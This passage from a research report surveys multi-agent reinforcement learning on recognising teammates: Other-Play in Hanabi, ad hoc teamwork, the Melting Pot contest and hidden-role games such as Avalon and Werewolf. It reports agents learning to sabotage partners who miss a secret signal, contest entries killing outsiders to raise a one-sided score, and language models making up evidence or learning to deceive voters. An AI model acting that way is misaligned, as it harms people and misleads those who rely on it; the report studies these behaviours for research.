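Other-Play gets agents to make that choice by scrambling names during training. Before each game, the program draws a random relabelling for each agent from those that leave the game's rules and payoffs unchanged, which are called its symmetries. What one agent sees as lever 3 may be lever 7 to its partner. "Pull lever 3" then fails most of the time, while "pull the odd one out" still works. In symbols, training looks for the policy that maximises

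E_φ [J(π¹, φ(π²))],

the average score when φ, a random symmetry, relabels everything the partner sees and does.

Hanabi is a harder test. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and they use a limited supply of hints about colour or rank to help partners play cards in the right order. A perfect score is 25. Permuting the five colours leaves the game unchanged, so Hu and colleagues gave each agent its own permutation. They added Other-Play to an existing method, SAD, with and without an extra training task of predicting whether a card is playable. They trained 12 networks for each combination.

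| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with other networks |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents scored only 2.52 because they were too trusting, not because they refused to cooperate. One SAD agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner, from another training run, took the hint to mean "play your second card". Each acted as if the other were its usual partner. Hanabi has no opponents, so these agents had never needed to check who they were playing with.

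Other-Play removes only the conventions that its relabelling disturbs. In one network trained with it, a hint of any colour meant "play your fifth card", and permuting the colours does not change that rule.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with networks that differed from it only in their random seed, so a good cross-play score doesn't guarantee that an agent can work with people.

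Applying Other-Play to team colours could stop agents from learning an absolute label, such as "blue", without making them any less reliant on labels. Suppose each agent in a red-against-blue game had its own random relabelling of the two colours, so that A's team looked blue to A and red to B. The rule "help blue" would stop working, but "help whoever has my colour" would still work because each agent would see its whole team in the same colour.

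### Cross-play since 2020

A designer has to know a game's symmetries before using Other-Play, and finding them is computationally hard. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, avoided the problem by training a series of policies, each of which learns to play with the one below it. Hu and colleagues had tried the same approach and never scored above 2.48 in cross-play. Cui and colleagues instead trained all the levels at the same time, and scored competitively. They call any arbitrary convention that strangers don't share a "handshake". This report uses the word only for conventions that check who the partner is, whereas most conventions in Hanabi convey information about cards.

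Forkel and colleagues found a simpler remedy, a large entropy bonus. Most training programs already have a setting for this bonus, which rewards agents for keeping the probabilities of different actions spread out. In the one-move game, a player whose partner acts completely at random earns (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = 1/3 on average from action 1, the same from action 2, and 1 from action 3. A large bonus keeps the partner close to random for long enough that the agents learn to prefer action 3. After training, the agents take whichever action has become most likely.

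Forkel and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of this training, a large enough bonus leads to the same policy from any starting point. In Hanabi, two-player teams trained with a small bonus scored 24.51 with their training partners and 15.45 with strangers. With a bonus five times as large, they scored 24.48 and 24.45. In four-player games, the score among strangers rose from 0.31 to 24.10. The agents had failed with strangers almost entirely because of private conventions, and giving these up barely lowered their scores with training partners.

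The remedy doesn't work everywhere. In Yokai, a newer environment for testing coordination, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that agents could hardly learn the task. Some good strategies also depend on a partner acting almost predictably, which a large bonus prevents.

Cross-play has another weakness as a test of play with strangers, because the "strangers" usually run on the same code. Wolski and colleagues therefore built 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai that differed in details such as network type and learning rate schedule. Half of them learned the game too poorly to use. Agents from the other 11 averaged 4.89 when paired with another run of the same version and 4.85 when paired with a different version. So agents trained from different random seeds are a fair substitute for agents written by different programmers, at least for this method and environment. All of these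 agents were trained with Other-Play, so the experiment doesn't cover partners that learned in some other way.

Removing conventions can also leave strangers with no basis for coordinating. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two agents must choose the same one of five cards. Ordinary self-play agents solved it with their own partners but fell to chance (0.2) with strangers. Other-Play agents were at chance with everyone, because the relabelling had removed colour and position as cues, so no card stood out.

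Benintendi and colleagues then let each agent see which part of the image its partner's network was attending to, and trained the agents to look there too. These agents scored 0.87 with their training partners and 0.82 with strangers. Without this view, they performed no better than chance, and agents trained without the relabelling went back to private conventions. The successful agents settled on a card during the game, much as two people might by following each other's gaze.

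### Ad hoc teamwork

In zero-shot coordination, both partners have trained to play with strangers, and neither has time to learn about the other. In ad hoc teamwork, the teammates may never have trained to play with strangers, but the agent can study how they play. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed an ad hoc teamwork test in which the agent first gets recordings of ten games that its future teammates played among themselves.

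The agent in these tests has to find out how its teammates act, but not which agents are its teammates. *ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) also has an agent infer what the others want, by predicting whether each of them likes, dislikes or is indifferent to various aspects of a cooking task. This is close to inferring shared interest, but the paper uses "teammate" for any other agent in the group, so the inference affects how an agent plans around the others, not which of them count as teammates.

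Most of this research places a single trained agent among strangers. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) consider several trained agents at once, as when robots from two companies must lift a box together in a warehouse. A program controls some members of the team, and the number it controls can change between episodes. All members share one reward, and Wang and colleagues assume that the uncontrolled members do not work against it.

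A small game shows why copying a good individual isn't enough. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. The uncontrolled agents choose 1 with probability 1/3.

- With one controlled agent that chooses 1 with probability p, the team wins with probability p(2/3)² + (1 − p) × 2 × (1/3)(2/3) = 4/9, whatever p is.
- With two controlled agents that both follow the same policy, the best choice is p = 1/3, and the team again wins 4/9 of the time.
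- With two controlled agents of which one always plays 1 and the other always plays 0, the team wins whenever the stranger plays 0, which is 2/3 of the time.

The two agents gain by dividing up the roles, and they don't need to recognise each other to do so. Always playing 1 does no worse than any other policy when an agent is alone among strangers, so the agent can keep that role whether or not its teammate is present. Recognition would matter if the best role depended on who else was there.

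For larger tasks, Wang and colleagues developed a method called POAM. As an agent plays, one network condenses what it has observed into a list of numbers that describes its teammates. The network is trained so that this list can be used to predict what the teammates see and do next, and the agent's policy uses the list to choose actions. The predictions improve during an episode as the agent sees more of its teammates.

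POAM was tested on a chase game and four StarCraft battles, with teammates from teams trained by five other learning algorithms. It earned higher final rewards than every alternative on three of the five tasks. Its scores fell when the teammates came from new training runs, but they were still higher than those of a version without the teammate description, significantly so on three tasks and by a smaller margin on the other two.

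These scores measure only coordination. In the StarCraft battles, unfamiliar teammates appear as allies, which agents cannot attack. An agent that mistook one for an enemy could do little more than fail to support it, and the score would drop just as it would if the agent recognized its teammate but misunderstood what it was doing.

### Agents that learn to sabotage strangers

Agents can learn to work against an unfamiliar partner in a cooperative game if training rewards them for it. Researchers discovered this by accident while trying to produce varied training partners, because an agent that has practised with many styles of play should cope better with a human. One way to encourage a new style is to reward a pair of agents for scoring well together and badly with every earlier pair.

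*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) explains how agents exploit this reward. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup together, one cook first puts a plate in an odd place. A partner from the same training run picks it up, and the two then cook normally. If the partner leaves the plate there, the first cook treats the partner as a stranger and sabotages the game. Pairs from different runs may cook in exactly the same way once the plate is picked up, so a low score when they are mixed is not evidence that their styles differ.

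This is a handshake in the strict sense, and nobody programmed it. Handshakes can therefore emerge in trained networks as well as in the small evolved strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The cook sabotages any partner who doesn't know the signal, even one who would have been entirely helpful. Agents in Hanabi did the same, playing unplayable cards to end the game quickly.

The agent behaved this way because training rewarded it for a high score with a familiar partner and a low score with a stranger. A team game would reward the same policy if the agent's teammates always trained with it and its opponents never did. Self-play would not, because both sides know the greeting. The cooking result shows that an agent can learn such a policy, but it is only weak evidence of how often ordinary team training would produce one, because most team games also supply a team label.

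Sarkar and colleagues made the signal unreliable. Their training games begin with a random mixture of moves from familiar and unfamiliar pairings, then switch without notice to a familiar pair that earns the normal reward. After the switch, an untouched plate may be left over from the mixture, so a cook that responded to it with sabotage would lose points. An agent that learned from the resulting range of partners cooked better with people than agents from ordinary self-play did.

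Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) say in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* that sabotage is still a problem for methods of this type. They define self-sabotage as behaviour against the agent's own interest in the underlying game. In their example, one player has an option, E, that gives both players −1 whatever the partner does. An agent tasked with lowering its partner's score will always choose E, and the partner learns nothing useful from it.

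Their remedy is to allow an agent only those policies that would be best with at least one possible partner. Each agent is rewarded only for doing well with a special partner, never for doing harm. The partner's role is to steer the agent towards policies that clash with others.

### The Melting Pot contest

In all of these cooperative games, the stranger receives the same reward as the agent, at least once training is over. The 2023 Melting Pot contest removed this shared reward. It attracted more than 600 participants, who submitted agents for four games (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Melting Pot Contest*). The organisers then placed these "focal" agents among "background" agents that the participants had not trained.

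| Game | Players | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Claim walls by painting them, and remove others from the game with a beam |
| Clean Up | 7 | Pick apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a river |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Plant and eat berries, which ripen faster when one colour dominates |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Collect resources that stand for cooperating or defecting, then meet other players |

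In some scenarios, the focal agents were in the majority and a few strangers visited. In others, the focal agents were the visitors. Some background agents cleaned the river only if others did, and some cooperated until a player had defected against them a set number of times.

Entrants could practise on 22 public scenarios and had the code for the background agents in them. The final evaluation used 51 scenarios they had not seen, with 80 episodes per submission. Twenty-three teams took part in it, and 8 beat the best existing baseline.

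The organisers wanted to promote cooperation that benefits everybody, but the score was the average return of the focal agents alone:

score = (1/m) Σ cᵢRᵢ

Here m is the number of focal agents, Rᵢ is player i's return, and cᵢ is 1 for a focal agent and 0 for a background agent. Suppose two focal agents and one background agent equally share territory worth 30 points, so the score is 10. If the focal agents kill the background agent and destroy 6 points' worth of territory in doing so, they get 12 each. The score rises to 12, although the group's total return falls by 6 points.

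This formula made the focal agents a team, because entrants gained from any focal agent's earnings and lost nothing when a background agent did poorly. But the agents received no team label and could communicate only through their actions. Rogers and colleagues had faced the same problem in the 2004 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, and several contest entrants arrived at their solution.

### How the entrants' agents recognised each other

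The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the leading entries, including one from a team called Marlshmallows, which wrote fixed rules for every game. Its agents began Territory: Rooms with a set sequence of turning and firing the beam that paints walls. They treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a background player.

Walls and distance hid about half of the other players at the start, so the agents also needed a greeting for players they met later. When two players first saw each other, each had to fire the painting beam. Background players also use that beam and might fire it at the right moment by accident, so Marlshmallows had its agents count how often they saw each player fire. A focal agent never needs more than eight greetings because there are only eight other players, so the agents treated anyone they saw firing more than eight times as a background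 player. As with retaliation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, later behavior can override a signal that a stranger matched by chance.

In Clean Up, the agents recognised each other by where they stood. Agents from the team Marlshmallows walked to the west wall and lined up side by side. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others picked apples. Agents from another team, monkey_king, lined up where the river meets the grass and counted their teammates at step 30. With two focal agents, one ate and the other cleaned when necessary. With three, one cleaned and two ate. With four or more, one cleaned full-time and another part-time.

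Missing the signal had different consequences in different games. Background players could knock out a monkey_king agent with a beam before the agent reached the line. The agent then took the part-time cleaning role by default and lost some apples. In Territory: Rooms, a player that missed Marlshmallows' greeting became a target.

At the start of Territory: Rooms, agents from a team called rookie painted an agreed pattern, colouring only the middle of the wall in each of the four directions, and looked for others doing the same. They then began taking territory from everyone else.

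Rookie's plan for Allelopathic Harvest used colour to identify teammates. Attacking a friend by mistake was very damaging there, but sparing an enemy could get an agent killed. Once the berries were all one colour, rookie's agents were supposed to turn blue, an unpopular colour that background players were unlikely to have. But the team's display code had the numbers for red and blue swapped. The team discovered this only on the last day and blamed it for poor results in that game.

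This was an accidental label failure, but its effect can't be isolated because rookie lists other weaknesses in its agents and does not compare them with a corrected version. To identify teammates, a colour mark has to be common within the team and rare outside it. If every rookie agent had the same error, they may still have matched each other, but in a colour that many background players also had. Red was the prevailing crop in one of the public scenarios.

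Some entries did not try to recognise their own side. In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, monkey_king's agents tried to cooperate with everybody and switched to defecting after five defections against them. In training for Allelopathic Harvest, a team called Tess-v1 gave its agents a reward of 1 for killing a player that planted berries of any colour except red and a penalty of 0.1 for killing one that planted red. Both applied whether the player was focal or background.

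That hostility was hard to sustain in self-play because every copy eventually planted red, which left no targets, and the agents' learned value for attacking faded. Adding players that acted at random restored the hostility in Tess-v1.

### Killing the only outsider

A hand-written entry got the highest score in the contest. The organisers found that background players often did badly alongside the highest-scoring teams. In one episode of Territory: Rooms, two focal agents began with a single background agent nearby. The focal agents killed it, then divided the territory peacefully.

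Focal agents could also coordinate without violence. In one Clean Up scenario, the background agents would clean the river if a focal agent started to. The focal agents lined up to identify each other, one of them cleaned just enough to get the background agents to start, and then all the focal agents left to eat apples.

People designed these handshakes and decided what would happen to anyone who failed them, so the contest gives little reason to think that reinforcement learning would produce the same behaviour. It does show that recognising teammates can improve a score that counts only one side, and that simple signals are enough to do this in a crowded game. Trivedi and colleagues found that hand-written entries neglected background players particularly severely. They had expected that learned policies wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background agents, and had not planned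 for entrants who would program their agents to do so.

The entrants' accounts also suggest that learning to tell focal agents from others is hard. The group MeltingTeam thought the ideal policy in the Prisoner's Dilemma game was to cooperate with focal agents and defect against the rest. But it judged the two too hard to tell apart from images, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone. Rookie also used a learned network, but had to add its recognition signals by hand.

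Learned entries had little chance to discover a handshake, though. Many trained mainly with copies of themselves, or with players that stood idle or moved at random. MeltingTeam tried training with background agents from the public scenarios, but this slowed the work without helping much, and the group left them out of its final entry. An agent that never meets a competent stranger has no one to distinguish its teammates from, so the learned agents' milder behaviour may reflect this gap in their training more than any general tendency to treat strangers well.

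### Telling a clumsy partner from a hostile one

The tests differ in whether harming a stranger was possible and whether it brought the agent any benefit.

| Test | Does the stranger share the agent's reward? | Does harming the stranger pay? | What a bad result for the stranger indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-play in Hanabi | Yes | No | Failure to coordinate |
| N-agent ad hoc teamwork | Yes | No | Failure to coordinate |
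| Cross-play after training for low cross-play scores | Yes in the game, but training reversed it | Yes, during training | Either one, until someone examines the play |
| Melting Pot contest | No | Often | Neglect, exploitation or attack, depending on the game |

Lauffer and colleagues' condition can help distinguish honest mistakes from sabotage in doubtful cases in a cooperative game. The test is whether the action would be best with at least one possible partner. In Forkel and colleagues' one-move game, action 1 is best with a partner who also plays 1, so a clash that scores −2 is an honest mistake. Choosing option E is sabotage because it is never best with any partner.

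The condition does not help once agents compete. Attacking an opponent is often the best move in a team game, and killing the background agent was a rational way to raise the contest score. An experimenter then has to check whether the agent attacks players whose gains it shares.

A test for a team-trained agent would put a stranger on its side, with the correct label and the same reward, in a game that permits friendly fire. The experimenter would compare how often the agent attacks the stranger with how often it attacks its usual partner in similar positions. If the rates are equal but the team plays worse than it does with the usual partner, the agent and the stranger have only failed to coordinate. If the agent attacks the stranger more often, unfamiliar behaviour has overridden the label. Capture-the-flag agents have played alongside human teammates, but the tests in the table either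 gave the agents no opponents, ruled out attacks on allies or gave the agents no team label.

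## Games in which team membership is hidden

In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Mafia and Avalon, players belong to teams, but most don't know who else is on their team. Unlike in ad hoc teamwork, an agent has to work out which players are its teammates from how they act.

### Updating on conduct

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal player would do this. In odds form, it is

odds after = odds before × P(action | teammate) / P(action | opponent).

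Suppose A plays two-against-two soccer without team labels. One of the three other players is its teammate, so the odds that C is the one start at 1 to 2. C then passes to A. A teammate is four times as likely to do this as an opponent, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds become 4 to 2, or 2 to 1, and the probability that C is the teammate rises from 1/3 to 2/3. Because A has only one teammate, the probability for each of the other two players falls from 1/3 to 1/6. If C next does something that an opponent is twice as likely to do as a teammate, the odds drop to 1 to 1.

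The rule's accuracy depends on how well A can predict how teammates and opponents will act. An opponent that imitates a teammate brings the likelihood ratio close to 1, so A learns almost nothing from watching it. A can also count the same evidence more than once. If three players make the same accusation and A doubles the odds for each one, the odds rise eightfold. But if two of the players are only repeating the first, the odds should no more than double.

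### Teammates as joint planners

Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, derived the likelihoods from the assumption that teammates plan together. For each possible division of a group into teams, their program computes what the agents would do if teammates chose their actions jointly to maximise their total reward, while agents outside the team acted in their own interest. It then compares these predictions with what the agents did. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's expected future reward and β sets how reliably agents choose the best action.

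The program was tested on a grid game with three hunters. A hare is worth 1 point to the hunter who catches it. Catching a stag takes at least two hunters, who split 20 points. The first catch ends the game.

Suppose a hunter must choose either a stag or a hare, and β is 1. If it is working with another hunter, the stag is worth 20 to the pair and the hare 1, so it almost certainly chooses the stag. If it is alone, the stag is worth 0 and the hare 1, so it chooses the stag with probability e⁰/(e⁰ + e¹) = 0.27. A teammate is therefore 3.7 times as likely as a lone hunter to choose the stag. Choosing the hare is much stronger evidence, because a lone hunter does so 73% of the time and a teammate about once in 180 million choices.

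Most real moves are less decisive because a hunter can still turn back, but a single move can sometimes be decisive. In one scene, a hunter seemed to be following another towards a stag and then went for a hare, which reversed the judgements of both the program and human observers.

Those observers were 37 people who watched nine scenes and rated, at three points in each, whether each pair of hunters was cooperating. The program's estimates closely followed their ratings whether all three hunters were working together, two were, or none. The program was usually more confident than the people were, and in one scene they recognised a team sooner than it did. Its predictions of the hunters' next moves had a correlation of more than 0.7 with people's predictions, and it did better than a version without joint planning.

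The method relies on evidence of shared interests rather than shared habits, so it could recognise two hunters as a team even if they had never met. However, these hunters were not trying to deceive anyone, and the program knew the rules and rewards. Cooperating also always meant converging on the same place, so people could have judged who was cooperating by that alone. The calculation becomes much harder as the number of agents grows.

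### Ruling out impossible teams in Avalon

In Avalon, some players have good reason to deceive. Three of the five players belong to the Resistance and two are spies. Only the spies and one member of the Resistance, Merlin, know who is on which side. In each round, players propose two or three people for a mission and vote on the proposal. The players on the mission secretly choose whether it succeeds, and a single spy can make it fail. The spies win after three failed missions, and the Resistance wins after three successful ones unless a spy called the Assassin then identifies Merlin.

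Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built the agent DeepRole for this game in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019). DeepRole keeps a probability for each of the 60 possible assignments of roles (ten pairs of spies, times three Merlins, times two Assassins). It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, using strategies it has computed for every player, and then sets the probability of any assignment that contradicts the results to zero.

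Suppose DeepRole is playing Resistance and a mission by players 1 and 2 fails. The four other players could form six pairs of spies, and the failure rules out the pair of 3 and 4. If the remaining five pairs are equally likely, the chance that player 1 is a spy rises from 1/2 to 3/5, and the chance for player 3 falls to 2/5. Without this elimination step, DeepRole would calculate each player's likelihood separately and could still assign some probability to both 1 and 2 being loyal.

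DeepRole learned through self-play, without any human games, and then played people on a website. When it joined four humans, its team won 60.0% of games, compared with 48.1% for a human in the same position. Its advantage on the Resistance side, where it had to infer the teams, is less certain. It won 51.4% of those games and humans won 40.3%, but its rate comes from only 37 games and has a standard error of about 8 points. DeepRole did not use the players' chat and made its inferences only from proposals, votes and missions. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) later calculated exactly how often each side should win under optimal play, for versions of Avalon with up to six players.

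### Confidence and risk in Red-10

DeepRole updates its beliefs using a rule that its designers programmed. *Classifying Ambiguous Identities in Hidden-Role Stochastic Games with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces identity detection reinforcement learning (IDRL), which instead trains neural networks to identify teammates. Han, Li and colleagues tested IDRL on Red-10, a four-player card game.

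The players who hold the two red tens form one team, the Landlords, and the others are the Peasants. A player with both red tens plays alone against the other three. The first player to run out of cards wins the game for their team. Playing a red ten reveals which team its owner is on, but players can hold the card back.

IDRL's relation network uses the history of play and the agent's own cards to estimate, for each other player, a confidence between 0 and 1 that the player is a teammate. During training, it learns from the true teams. A second network, the danger network, estimates the risk of trusting the wrong player. The agent treats a player as a teammate if the confidence is higher than the estimated risk, and as an opponent otherwise. It then follows one of four policies trained in advance for different arrangements of teammates and opponents.

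The danger network learns to predict t/T, where t is the current step and T is the last step of the game. It therefore learns roughly how much of the game has passed, not how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose an agent's confidence in another player stays at 0.45. The agent cooperates with that player a fifth of the way through the game, when the risk is about 0.2, and competes three fifths of the way through, when the risk is about 0.6, although it has learned nothing new about the player.

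In a final stage of training, Han and colleagues adjust both networks to increase the reward

r = ΣQ − λL,

where Q is the expected return from the agent's actions, L is the error of the two networks, and λ sets how much the error matters. The networks can then become slightly less accurate if this leads to better play.

| Opponent | IDRL's win rate |
|---|---|
| Mean-field reinforcement learning | 54.8% |
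| Combinational Q-learning | 65.0% |
| DouZero | 71.9% |
| Random play | 72.1% |
| Hand-written rules | 85.2% |

Some of these opponents were weak. DouZero, designed for a related three-player game, did no better against IDRL than random play, and the hand-written rules did worse. The best comparison is the mean-field method, which learns to respond to the average behaviour of the other players. IDRL won 64.0% of games against it when one player faced three and 54.8% when teammates sat side by side, but only 47.8% when they sat opposite each other.

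Identifying teammates improved the system's results much more than estimating danger did. The complete system won 71.9% of games against a version without the two networks, and between 53.4% and 54.7% against versions that replaced the danger network with a fixed number.

The relation network also developed a bias based on seat position. When it had little evidence, it rated the player before the agent as a likely teammate and the player after the agent as a likely opponent. The next player has to beat the agent's cards, which can look hostile whichever side that player is on. Seat position affected the network's ratings much as a colour would, although it gave no information about teams.

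### Learning to detect and to deceive

In Red-10, the red tens are explicit clues to team membership. Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) created *Hidden Agenda*, a game in which agents have to judge who is on their team mostly by what they see others do. Four Crewmates collect fuel for their ship while an Impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. At intervals, everyone votes on whom to remove. The game assigns colours at random in every episode, so colour doesn't reveal an agent's role.

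The researchers trained a standard learning agent's memory to predict everyone's role, and gave the true roles to the part of the network that estimates future reward. Both additions were used only during training. In five of ten training runs, the Impostor came to win most games by freezing the Crewmates. In three runs, the Crewmates usually won by voting out the Impostor, and in the other two they usually won by collecting enough fuel. In ten runs without the additions, the Impostor always came to dominate.

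The same agent was the Impostor in every game of a training run, so the Crewmates may have learned its particular habits instead of general signs of hostility. The Impostor was also learning to behave more like the Crewmates. In the runs where the Crewmates did well, they learned to predict roles sooner, but by the end their predictions were about equally accurate in every run. In the runs where fuel decided most games, the Crewmates also formed pairs that stayed close together and tended to vote alike.

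| | DeepRole | IDRL | Hidden Agenda agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Proposals, votes and mission results | Cards played | Movement, freezing and votes |
| How it infers sides | Programmed Bayesian update | Network trained on the true teams | Memory trained on the true roles |
| How the inference affects play | The agent searches for a strategy that suits its beliefs | The agent chooses between four policies | The agent learns to use its memory |

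### Teams without labels or fixed sides

All of these games fix the teams before play starts. Baker's agents have neither fixed teams nor team labels, so his training with random, uncertain shared rewards is the main test of whether agents use shared interest as a sign of who is a teammate.

Each agent gets only noisy readings of how rewards are shared, but it knows how noisy they are. Suppose A's reward either includes C's with a weight of 0.5 or doesn't include it at all, and A gets a reading of 0.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, this reading is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely if C's reward counts as if it doesn't. If the standard deviation is 1, it is only 1.13 times as likely, and A has to judge by C's behaviour. C may have had a clearer reading of the same relationship, so A can learn something from C's behaviour that its own reading didn't show.

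After training, Baker removed the noise and the shared rewards. In one test, Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents chooses another agent or sits the round out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gets 1. If Alice switches from her partner Bob to Eve, and Eve chooses her too, Alice gets 3 points that round, including 1 because Bob still chose her. Bob loses 2.

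Agents trained with purely selfish rewards formed no pairs and earned nothing. Baker's agents divided into pairs that often lasted for most of the game, and the pairs were more stable when training involved more uncertainty. The agents also defected more often against a player they had watched always defect against others than against one they had watched always cooperate, even though they had never played either of them.

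This shows that agents can form alliances based on behaviour alone, but it only partly tests whether they recognise shared interests. An agent that simply returns favours could form the same alliances without working out who gains from what. Baker also gave the agents accurate information during testing that they shared no rewards, so they had no hidden common interest to discover. A more direct test would keep the readings noisy, secretly tie C's reward to A's, and check whether A began to help C.

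The alliances were also imperfect. In the survival game where two agents ganged up on a third, agents Baker trained in fixed teams of two and one controlled the food more consistently and earned more than agents without fixed teams.

### Language models that learn to find the hidden team

Language models can use what players say as well as what they do. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a text version of Among Us, the video game that also inspired Hidden Agenda, in which four crewmates try to identify one imposter. They trained each crewmate to predict the imposter after every message, and rewarded speakers for raising the other crewmates' confidence in the right answer. For example, if a message raises the probabilities that the other three crewmates assign to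 the true imposter from 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the speaker receives a reward of 0.6, the total increase.

With these additions, crewmates won twice as often as crewmates trained only on the game's own rewards. They won 51% to 56% of games even against imposters trained to mislead them. However, they sometimes made up evidence to persuade others to vote for the right player.

When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes found it easier to identify the imposter by staying silent during discussions and voting out the only player who spoke. They won nearly every game this way at first, but they would also have voted out an innocent newcomer who spoke. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this convention by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so that the others could no longer treat every speaker as the imposter.

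In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for identifying which side each player was on from game transcripts. The training raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy in Avalon from about 55% to 78% and changed how the model used evidence.

| Stage of the game | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
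|---|---|---|
| First mission | 58% | 71% |
| Second mission | 48% | 85% |
| Third mission | 41% | 80% |

Before training, the model became less accurate as the game went on, although it had more evidence. After training, it did better on the later missions than on the first.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a model to play complete games of Werewolf, in which villagers vote to remove hidden werewolves who kill at night. The model played all the villagers and won 72% to 96% of games against nine models it had not played against in training. But a single opposing model played all the werewolves, so the trained model could have told the sides apart by style of speech. To rule this out, the researchers would have to put different models on the same team.

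Villagers can come to sound alike by copying each other. In one game described by He and colleagues, the Seer, a villager who can check one player's role each night, accused two players. The other three villagers repeated most of the Seer's speech word for word, and all four voted out a werewolf. Copying helps the village if the first speaker is right, but it adds no new evidence.

The same kind of training can also make models better at hiding. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a model played every role in Werewolf and learned to steer votes towards villagers, which raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%. *CaM-Wolf* (2026), another trained Werewolf agent, won 82% of its games as a werewolf and 38% as a villager, and it identified roles correctly only 32.6% of the time.

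### Whether winning is enough to teach inference

Most of these agents learned from the correct answers about which side each player was on. Training only on rewards for winning often failed to teach the same skill. When Sarkar and colleagues trained crewmates only on the game's rewards, the crewmates soon voted for every player with equal probability, even if they started from a model that could identify imposters. Zhang and colleagues found that training on wins gave unstable results in most of the six games they tried. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88 and later fell to 0.38.

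The Assassin in Avalon was an exception. It improved steadily from wins and losses alone, while models that played Merlin or an ordinary member of either side did not. The Assassin can win at the end by naming Merlin, so its reward depends directly on identifying him. Baker's agents also learned without anyone telling them the right answers, but in his games they did badly if they misjudged whom to trust.

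An agent can therefore learn to infer sides when its reward depends closely on getting them right. Ordinary team training gives the agent correct team labels and rewards it for winning, so it has much less incentive to learn this. Results from hidden-role games don't show that agents will learn to infer sides in ordinary team games.

### After a wrong inference

Agents can mistakenly compete with their own teammates. In one game of Red-10, a player held both red tens and didn't play them, so the three Peasants remained unsure of each other. As the estimated risk grew, each Peasant began to compete with everyone, hindering its two teammates as well as its one opponent. Under IDRL's rule, agents compete by default with anyone whose side is still unclear late in the game.

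In Hidden Agenda, players who are unsure who the Impostor is can vote out an innocent teammate. Kopparapu and colleagues describe an episode in which the orange Impostor tried to freeze the pink Crewmate and missed. The others seemed unsure which of the two had fired, and they voted pink into jail. The Impostor then tried to freeze the green Crewmate and missed again. Green immediately voted against orange, purple eventually switched its vote to orange, and the Crewmates won with pink still in jail.

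Language models can also suspect the wrong player because they trust the accuser. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, tested 40 models that had no special training for Werewolf. The models rated players from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a werewolf) and then reported how an accusation changed their view. If they already trusted the accuser, their suspicion of the accused rose by 0.94 points when the accuser was a villager and by 0.96 when the accuser was a werewolf. But when models with at least 30 billion parameters already distrusted a werewolf, its accusation made them slightly less suspicious of the accused on average.

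Persuasive players can make such mistakes worse. In another experiment, when Zhang and colleagues told an untrained four-billion-parameter model to plan how to influence the others, its villagers' win rate fell from 21% to 12%. When they also told it to track who was likely to be a werewolf, the win rate rose to 34%. Copying can have a similar effect. In a word game that He and colleagues had kept out of training, the hidden player repeated an innocent player's clue and accusation, and the group voted out another innocent player.

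Whether an agent recovers from wrongly suspecting a teammate depends partly on how it treats that teammate. If agent A puts the odds that player B is an opponent at 9 to 1, A needs evidence nine times as likely from a teammate as from an opponent to reach even odds. If A attacks B in the meantime, B may fight back, and A may take this as confirmation that B is an opponent. Baker points to a similar danger in tit for tat, where one mistaken defection can start a cycle of retaliation that the players never escape. If A removes B from the game, B can no longer change A's mind.

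## Team membership inside the network

The Avalon agent DeepRole stores its beliefs about who is on which side as 60 probabilities that anyone can look up. A network that learned only from rewards has no such list, so researchers have to search its internal values for any distinction between teammates and opponents, then check whether it affects whom the agent helps or attacks. One of the most detailed attempts with team-trained agents is DeepMind's capture-the-flag study.

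### Thirty agents and two colours

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained on a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two play for five minutes. A player scores by taking the flag from the opponents' base and carrying it back to its own base while its own team's flag is there. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag it is carrying and is sent back to its base.

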